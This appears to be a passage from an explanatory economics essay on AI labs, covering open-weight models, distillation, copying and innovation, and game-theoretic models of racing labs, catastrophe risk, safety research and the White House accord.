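Here *Q* is the deployer's effort in the first period, which equals how much people use the app; *k* is the strength of learning from that use; and *η* is the incumbent's openness in the first period.

One of the paper's numerical examples, worked through for three values of *k*, gives these results:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Fee in first period | Openness (at most 1.5) | Deployer's effort in first period | Model used in second period | Incumbent's total profit |
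|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Entrant's | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent's | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent's | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens up completely, charges a high fee while it can and lets the deployer go. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. When learning is somewhat stronger, the incumbent becomes much less open to make switching harder (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it cuts its fee to encourage use, and the deployer gains so much experience that the incumbent can be fairly open again (Dominate).

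A law that required full openness would help in the middle case, because the deployer could adapt either model more easily. In the last case, it would reduce the total benefit to companies and users by about 3 percent. The incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period effort would fall from 5.4 to 3.1. The deployer's slightly higher effort in the second period would not make up for this.

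Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so they can't say how much research a lab would do, but their results show when the money comes in. Under Harvest, a lab has to recover its research costs before the rival arrives, as in the example of the four-month lead. If learning is strong, the lab can also earn something after rivals have caught up.

The evidence on learning is mixed. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay on who will pay for open models, argues that most models are now similar enough for users to swap them within the same software. That suggests learning is weak or carries over between models. But most companies in the Azure data did nearly all their work with a single model, which would make sense if switching were difficult. Xu and colleagues find that when experience carries over, an incumbent has more trouble keeping customers, and the harm from a full-openness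 law can disappear.

A lab can also build the app itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. It then pays no fee for the model and has more reason to adapt it well. Xu and colleagues find that this benefits the combined company and its users if learning is strong. If learning is weak, both can lose, because the app is tied to one model when a rival's might be cheaper to adapt.

### Why companies pay for models they give away

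A company may give a model away in order to sell something that people use with it. Alibaba, for example, publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. According to Xu and colleagues, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen by August 2026. That count shows how widely people adapt the models, but not how many customers pay Alibaba to run them.

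Chip makers have a similar interest. If half the price of each chip is profit, an open model that costs $500 million to train pays for itself when it leads to $1 billion of extra chip sales. Copying can raise a chip maker's return on a model even though it reduces a lab's, because each company that runs a copy needs hardware. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia also benefits when many smaller companies train and run models, because none of them is big enough to develop its own chips.

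A developer may also learn from the people who use its open models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to estimate how much openness is worth to the companies that choose it. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost. They conclude that companies expect to benefit later, because outside developers' work helps them improve their next model, which attracts more users. If so, publishing one model can raise the return on research into the next.

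This conclusion assumes that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness to fit the choices companies made, then attributed what short-term income could not explain to later benefits. Extra chip sales, prestige or government support might explain some of it instead. A few years ago, outside developers wrote much of the software for running and refining open models. *Open Weight Durability* also suggests that these developers may be less useful now, because that software works with almost any model.

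China's government may be another source of money. Artzi thinks Chinese open-model labs probably benefit from industrial policy, but warns that outsiders can't tell how much of their funding comes from subsidies. Subsidised labs could keep releasing models even if no private company could do so profitably. American labs would then have to compete with free models that kept improving even if they made no money.

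Most developers have less reason to release their models openly as those models get better. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewards of open and closed models. A developer that opens its model gains reputation and leaves users to pay for running it, while one that keeps its model closed pays the running costs but shares in the revenue. A weak model earns little revenue unless other companies improve it, so some openness makes sense. Once a model is strong enough to sell without their help, the developer closes it.

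Recent releases mostly fit this pattern. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored 141, while GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later and kept closed, scored 150. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. It scored 155, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that came out twelve days later. The margins of error overlap, but Muse Spark would probably have been the best open-weight model if Meta had released its weights. *Open Weight Durability* observes that Meta has promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead, and predicts that a Chinese lab that took the lead would do the same.

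The lag therefore depends partly on which companies are behind. As long as several well-funded companies trail the leaders, some of them will probably publish their models. If they ran out of money or caught up, the old weights would remain available, but nobody would publish better ones. The best free model would then fall further behind each month, and the leading labs could charge more. Interconnects suggests that open developers may eventually lack the revenue to keep up with the frontier's growing research costs and turn to cheap, specialised models instead.

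### The dispute over distillation

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities through its own research.

Distillation was part of a wider public dispute over open-weight models in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, shook Silicon Valley by coming close to the performance of the best American models. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. In response, Nvidia and other companies signed a letter defending open weights, and PPC Land counted 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic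 was the only frontier lab that declined.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) mostly describes the benefits of open weights, such as lower costs, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. Its signatories describe distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. They accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a problem, but want targeted legal and commercial rules instead of sweeping restrictions.

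In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He argued that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. In his view, it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but no further. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with the signatories that targeted rules were the right response to distillation.

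So the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. They differ mainly on how serious the problem is and how much safety benefit to expect from open weights. Amodei says he worries that an authoritarian government could overtake the United States, and he wrote that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. Anthropic would still earn more if rivals took longer to copy its models, but so would OpenAI and Google, which signed the letter. Artzi suspects that many signatories were thinking about their own market position or publicity, so we can infer little from the list of names about what would be best for research.

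It is also unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation because of the timing and its technical limits, while others have found evidence for them. Epoch AI estimates that the lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but it might have widened more without distillation.

Suppose that distillation cuts the lag from eight months to four, and that a lead is again worth 10 a month. Three projects with different costs show what a lab would gain if it could prevent the copying:

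| Cost of research | Copies arrive after 4 months | Copies arrive after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Goes ahead, profit of 10 | Goes ahead, profit of 50 |
| 60 | Refuses | Goes ahead, profit of 20 |
| 100 | Refuses | Refuses |

The project that costs 60 would go ahead only with the longer lead, and over five years it would create 540 more than it cost, so preventing distillation is clearly worthwhile in that case. The cheapest project would go ahead anyway, so the longer lead would mainly move 40 from users to the lab, and people who couldn't afford the lab's price would have to wait another four months. Stricter rules therefore increase total benefits only if enough projects are like the one that costs 60. Nobody has published data on the projects that labs turn down, so we don't know how many are like that.

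If Amodei is right that copiers can't overtake the frontier, their progress also depends on it. Artzi points out that developers of distilled models would largely be free-riding on closed labs' spending. If closed labs did less research, open models would then improve more slowly too, and users of both would lose.

Labs can protect themselves without any new law, but their customers may pay for it. Interconnects expects labs to keep their best models in their own products for a while before offering them through a programming interface, partly to prevent distillation. This would lengthen the lead, and companies that build their own software would get each new model later. (If every discovery became public at once, on the other hand, labs would have little lead to race for.)

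### Does copying change how much research gets done, or only what kind?

Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT's business school, argues that open weights change only what gets built, who builds it and who profits, and don't threaten investment in AI as a whole. When an old frontier model becomes cheap, new uses become worthwhile, and chip makers, software companies and governments have more reason to pay for further improvements. The leading labs look for fields where a small lead is worth a lot, such as cybersecurity, or where they can get patents, such as medicine.

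Catalini compares the labs to American railways. More than 100 railway companies went into receivership after the Panic of 1893, but the tracks remained. By one estimate for 1890, railways returned 3.5 percent a year to their owners and 48 percent to society. The example shows that a technology can be very valuable even if its investors do badly, but not that investors would have built the railways if they had known how little they would earn.

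Better evidence comes from the economic historian Petra Moser's study of countries where anyone could legally copy an invention. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) uses records of nearly 33,000 exhibits at world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. Committees in each country chose what to send, and the fairs included both patented and unpatented inventions. The records therefore cover inventions from countries without patents, which patent counts would miss.

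Switzerland had no patent law, yet in 1851 it sent more exhibits per person than any other visiting country except Belgium. Denmark, which offered hardly any protection, ranked in the middle. After adjusting for population, Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the number of innovations.

Countries without patents produced different kinds of inventions. About a quarter of Swiss and Danish exhibits were scientific instruments such as watches and barometers, compared with an average of 8 percent across all countries. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing grew from 11 percent of its exhibits to over a third. Inventors in both fields could keep their methods secret. For example, twelve German experts tried and failed to reproduce a Swiss watch spring. Machinery was easier to copy, and countries without patents produced less of it. Moser concluded that introducing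 strong patent laws might change the direction of innovation more than its amount.

Moser (2012) found that 89 percent of British exhibits in 1851 were unpatented, which supports the idea that inventors can often manage without patents. She also found that inventors used patents most in industries where rivals could easily work out how a product was made.

Even so, the comparison with AI is weak. The countries without patents were small and could copy foreign inventions freely, and Moser thinks this made up for their weaker incentive to invent. Open-weight developers are in a similar position when they learn from closed labs. But the frontier labs as a group have nobody ahead of them to copy, so if they did less research, no outside inventions would fill the gap.

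Moser also had only two countries without patents at each fair, so even with thousands of exhibits, a large effect on the amount of innovation could be hard to detect. A nineteenth-century watchmaker could also try a new idea for far less than it costs to train a frontier model, so the hope of a modest profit could be enough. A lab has to convince investors that it will earn back billions of dollars.

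The history of margarine fits the AI market better. A French chemist, Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès, explained his method to Dutch manufacturers because he thought his French patent protected him. Two Dutch firms began making margarine in 1871, when the Netherlands had no patents. One of them later developed a better-tasting version and kept the method secret, and its rival still hadn't worked it out in 1905. Companies can do much the same with AI by taking an open model and improving it with private data. Catalini expects many companies that do this to match the frontier labs, for less money, at the tasks that matter to them.

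Copying and openness may increase the amount of innovation, not just change its direction. Donges and Selgert (2022) found that German states had significantly more world's fair exhibits after adopting Prussia's patent law. They argue that the law increased competition and helped knowledge spread.

Even if Catalini is right about AI investment as a whole, the labs could still do too little capability research. In Moser's data, inventors without patents moved away from machinery because others could copy it. If general capability is the easiest part of AI to copy, investment may similarly move to private data, specialised models and finished products. Total spending on AI would not fall, but less of it would go to improving the most capable models.

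## How does a danger shared by everyone change the answer?

Faster capability research could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance if a lab builds an AI it can't control because no one has yet learned how to make such systems safe. The lab and its rivals would lose their businesses, and everyone else could lose far more. The hazard externality is the part of this added risk that falls on others and that the lab doesn't take into account.

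Suppose a lab could earn an extra $10 billion by speeding up, but this would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If the catastrophe would cost the lab $500 billion, its expected loss is $5 billion, so it speeds up. If everyone else would lose $10 trillion, their expected loss is $100 billion. Unless other people gain at least $95 billion from the extra speed, the lab's decision does more harm than good, even though the lab accounted for its own expected loss.

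### When does a racing lab slow down?

Gan tries to measure this effect with a model of the race between labs. The model covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. Compute doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

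Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Some of the hazard comes from each month that a powerful model is in use, and some from each step to a more powerful one. Knowledge from safety research reduces both parts.

A month's delay therefore means that labs know more about safety when each new model arrives, but are exposed for longer to the models they already have. When labs use half their compute for capability research, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 percent of hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent. Gan calls the difference the value of a month, *V*, which is 8.3 percent when calculated from the unrounded figures. This reduction would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

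Whether a lab accepts the delay depends on what it would lose. Suppose each lab's business is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the lab that wins commercial leadership gets a further 3. With three equal labs, each can expect 2 in total. The rest of the calculation needs four numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Value lost when income arrives a month later | 0.25% |
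| *π* | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |
| *κ* | Strength of the contest: how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 |

With *κ* at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that waits a month while the others carry on lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. It therefore loses 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the 2 it expected. It loses another 0.25 percent because its income arrives later, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

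In return, the lab's own models become less dangerous, but its rivals' models do not. Total hazard falls by only a third of *V*. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if *V* ÷ 3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of labs, the point at which a racing lab stops speeding up is

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The lab's delay would also make its two rivals' businesses safer by a third of *V*, but the lab has no reason to count that benefit. This uncounted benefit is the hazard externality in the formula. It accounts for 0.5 of the 8.25 points, while the contest accounts for 7.5 and ordinary impatience for 0.25.

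Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. Hazard falls by the whole of *V*, no lab loses ground to another, and the only cost is that income arrives later. The labs as a group should therefore keep slowing down until

*V* = *r*,

which is 0.25 percent. A racing lab demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would demand together.

### How much faster is the race?

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
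|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent, because the labs' compute keeps growing. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as they started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the beginning. Gan assumes that compute grows at this rate whatever the labs do. If they bought fewer chips because they had less research to run, the research would take much longer to finish at the same share.

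With four labs instead of two, each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, and its own models account for less of the total danger. The value of a month that would persuade a lab to slow down rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 10.6 percent with four. Research rises much more, from 11 percent of compute to 95 percent. The other 5 percent goes to safety research, so four racing labs would serve no customers, which no real lab could afford for long. With three labs, halving the strength of the contest would cut research from 50 percent of compute to 8 percent. Because the results are so sensitive, they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

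Gan's comparison assumes that splitting the industry among more labs doesn't add danger by itself. If every new lab brought its own danger, each lab might do less research as others joined, but the total chance of catastrophe would still rise in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that share a fixed pool of resources and are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms divide the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety.

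The contest and the hazard externality make each other worse, so it is hard to say how much of the risk each one causes. In Gan's three-lab race, removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39 percent of the gap.

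### How much of the result is an assumption?

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes it as the group's judgement, not an estimate from data. Gan chose the 50 percent research share in advance, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would pick it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast and the danger is this great, but it can't show that labs do race this fast.

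Labs that spend half their compute on research might believe that the danger is small. In the model, labs choose a research share of at least 50 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, even when speed doesn't help them win the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the labs agree, we can't infer from their behaviour how strong the contest is.

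A bigger weakness is that labs in the model earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so only fear of catastrophe stops them from spending everything on research. Real labs hold back partly because they need the income from inference, as Dario Amodei explained, so their research share is a poor guide to how they weigh the prize against the danger.

Gan also tried a lower-risk case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would still cut research to less than 1 percent of compute and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. But the value of a month at the racing pace falls to 1.7 percent, and the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

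The common rule maximizes only the labs' joint profit, so even if every input were right, the gap between it and the race wouldn't prove that labs do too much research for society as a whole.

### What if the labs published everything?

In Gan's model, the race ends if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and speed no longer helps a lab win the prize.

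Publication also removes the hazard externality. If one lab cuts its research enough to delay the shared frontier by a month, its rivals arrive a month later too. Total hazard falls by all of *V* instead of a third of it, and the lab gives up only *r*. Each lab therefore chooses the same pace that the common rule would set.

Releasing open weights is very different because it publishes the finished product of research without revealing the experiments behind it or the lab's work on its next model. Labs also tend to release weights late or not at all. Closed models have recently led open-weight models by four months. At Gan's contest strength, a lead that long still improves a lab's odds against a rival by 35 percent, which would leave much of the race in place.

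Complete publication would have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, and they might not slow down. The model also assumes that labs pay nothing for research, which affects them only through timing and danger. If labs had to pay for it, each would be tempted to leave it to the others, and research could fall even below its level under the common rule.

### What would the White House accord change?

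On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Gan's account, each company agreed to set up four layers of safety checks:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
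- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not cover how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Making the checks compulsory would not change that incentive.

The accord could still reduce the danger if the audits led labs to do more safety research. In the model, if three racing labs each raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the gain by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because delay is worth less once AI systems are safer. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring the chance down to 4 percent. But the racing labs would again have no compute left for customers, so the model probably exaggerates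 how much they would speed up. It also doesn't measure how well the audits would work, such as whether they would stop the release of a dangerous AI system.

A common rule on research would raise legal problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan sees a case for treating limits on the pace of research differently from price agreements, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

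### Can labs slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, labs choose their pace once and never respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two labs watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh assume that knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while both labs' AI systems stay within what that knowledge can handle. Once either lab goes beyond it, a disaster that would permanently end both labs' profits becomes possible.

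Suppose that safety knowledge advances at half a lab's top speed. At top speed, a lab's own progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent. If both labs race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows an extra 5 percent a year, half the difference between 20 and 10. But a lab that keeps pace with safety while its rival races gives up 10 percent a year, half of its own 20. If the disaster rate is the same however far ahead of safety the labs are, these two figures determine what happens:

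| Yearly disaster rate when AI gets ahead of safety | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 10% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 10% | Both can keep pace with safety, but can't both race forever |

In the middle range, both labs would earn more by keeping pace with safety. But neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the other might keep racing. Each has to believe the other will hold back too.

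Keeping to the safe pace is harder when labs can hide their progress. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a disaster rate of 6 percent, the labs can keep to it only if each finds out within about two years that the other has sped up. At a disaster rate of 5.2 percent, they have to find out within about five months. At a disaster rate above 10 percent, even a long delay in finding out would not tempt a lab to race.

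The White House accord might therefore help by letting each lab learn sooner if a rival is speeding up, an effect that Gan's model can't represent. The companies agreed to meet regularly, and outside auditors will see unreleased models. However, the accord does not require the companies to publish audit results.

The two models also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for labs to hold back, because they can grow quickly without taking risks. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes labs race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. The effect depends on whether safety research makes some level of capability completely safe or only makes every level less dangerous.

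Firms may keep racing even when the danger is greater. Imagine two firms racing to build AGI. There is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both firms lose 100, whoever causes it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 100 and the loser gets nothing. The expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, for the winner and −60 for the loser. A firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since an even chance of winning gives it −40 instead of −60. If neither raced, both would get zero.

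Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race to reach AGI even though they expect to lose from it. Below that size, they can expect to gain. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can reduce the danger below the critical size and increases it above. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources give firms room for both safety and speed. Limiting every lab's compute could therefore increase the danger in a market with only a few labs.

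*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and argues that firms would race even if the danger were existential. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a high enough risk rules out an endless race. But in the example above, a firm that expected its rival to stay out would stay out too, because racing alone is worth −20. Restraint is possible, but only if each firm can see what the other is doing and respond in time.

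One lab might also try to lead by example. The Harris School reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. But in Gan's model, if one of three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. With *N* labs, rivals match a small slowdown with one of their own only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of a lab's business. This is always true with two labs, but with four the prize must be worth more than eight times the rest of the business.

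### Could rivals wait too long?

Competition can also make firms too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide when to release an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately or spend the first period testing it. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The first firm to release a safe product keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

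Two examples based on their formulas show how the result can go either way. In each example, the products are either all safe or all unsafe. A safe product earns a total of 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs its makers 100 in compensation.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the products are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a firm's test detects an unsafe product | 100% | 75% |
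| Market share kept by a firm that releases first | 80% | 60% |
| Each firm's profit if both wait | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| Each firm's profit if both release immediately | 17.5 | 10 |
| If only one releases: its profit, and its rival's | 26 and 9 | 4 and 16 |
| What the firms do | Both release | Both wait |

In the first example, each firm does better by releasing, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 17.5 instead of the 22.5 they would get by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first firm to release kept only 70 percent of the market, the firms could either both wait or both release, because each would do what it expected the other to do.

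In the second example, tests are less reliable and going first is worth less. Each firm would rather learn from its rival's release than take the risk itself, so both wait, although they would earn more if both released.

These comparisons still count only the firms' joint profit. Suppose users also gain 100 per period from a safe product. In the first example, immediate release is then best for society if an unsafe product does less than about 164 of harm in total, including what the firms pay. Below that limit, the "race to the bottom" would be good for society. In the second example the limit is about 237, and below it the firms' caution makes society worse off. A true catastrophe would do harm far above both limits, so society would be better off if the firms waited.

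Choi and colleagues model when a firm releases a product, not how much research it does. A lab that delays a release can keep training more capable models, so the delay offers only limited protection if those models are dangerous inside the lab. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage, which would not be possible if the firm had released the weights openly.

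### What would everyone lose by waiting?

Gan's condition can be extended to include users and bystanders. If all labs slow down together, a month's delay removes a fraction *V* of the danger to everything a catastrophe would destroy. The cost is one month of the benefits that better AI would have brought. At the racing pace, with *V* at 8.3 percent, the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than 12 months' worth of those benefits (1 ÷ 0.083). The limit is higher when the danger is smaller:

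| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month at the racing pace | Racing is too fast if a catastrophe would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 1 year of AI's benefits |
| 25% | 1.7% | 5 years |
| 10% | 0.63% | 13 years |
| 5% | 0.31% | 27 years |

A permanent loss of control over AI would probably be a larger loss than any of these amounts, since people would lose much of what they already have as well as the benefits of AI. But the last row is closer to that loss than it looks, because at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, benefits that last forever are worth only about 33 times one year's benefits today. The table also relies on Gan's assumptions about how much labs learn from an extra month.

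A catastrophe would also take away users' gains, so counting those gains doesn't automatically favour more speed. Choi and colleagues give an exact condition for when a single firm chooses the best release date for society. If users gain three times the firm's profit, the total harm from an unsafe product must be four times what the firm has to pay. The firm releases too early or takes risks it should avoid if the harm is greater, and is too cautious if the harm is smaller.

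Whether AI progress should continue despite a risk of human extinction also depends on how much people value becoming richer. Choi and colleagues report that in Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the answer depended crucially on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose people now value a year of life at five times their annual income. They can keep their present lives, or accept AI that multiplies everyone's income by *c* but might kill everyone. One group values a year at the new income at 5 + ln *c*, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. The other values it at 6 − 1/*c*, which never exceeds 6 however rich people become.

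| | Highest acceptable risk if incomes rise tenfold | Highest acceptable risk if incomes rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 32% | 58% |
| Value approaches a limit | 15% | 17% |

The first group would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for AI that raised incomes tenfold, while the second would refuse that risk however much AI raised incomes. If AI also helped people live longer, both might accept more risk, since extra years of life probably don't lose their value as quickly as extra income.

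People who disagree about whether AI is worth the risk might still agree that labs should slow down. In Gan's lower-risk case, the common rule makes the takeoff period about two and a half years longer, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent. Both groups would prefer that to racing.

Delay helps only if people use the time to learn. According to Choi and colleagues, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, shows that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. For example, an AI system might bring benefits of 10 a month but have a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000 if everybody used the system. If researchers will find any flaw within six months, waiting that long gives up benefits of 60 and avoids an expected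 loss of 200.

If the flaw would cause a loss of only 200, the expected loss would be 40, and starting immediately would be better. If researchers could find the flaw only by watching the system in use, waiting would achieve nothing. A trial with a tenth of users would be better, since its expected loss is only 20 when the full loss is 1,000. But a trial is a bad idea if the harm could spread beyond its participants and nobody could reverse it.

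In Gan's model, there is no case for slowing down if labs learn nothing about safety. A month's delay then only prolongs the danger from existing models, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Gan's companion paper on compute cites a related result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who found that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is not safe, as in a world that already had dangerous AI and needed better technology to defend itself.

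How much customers lose depends on how labs make room for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a lab that first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops AI at the usual speed. The lab's compute grows in the meantime, so capability research then takes a smaller share of it. In the version Gan designed for the case where safety research is unproductive, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years, but all of it over the first two.

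A lab could instead take the compute for safety research from its customers and keep capability research unchanged. In the companion paper, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case, without delaying any new model. Customers lose about two months of services during the takeoff period. A lab could therefore be taking far too much risk because it does too little safety research, even if it does the right amount of capability research.
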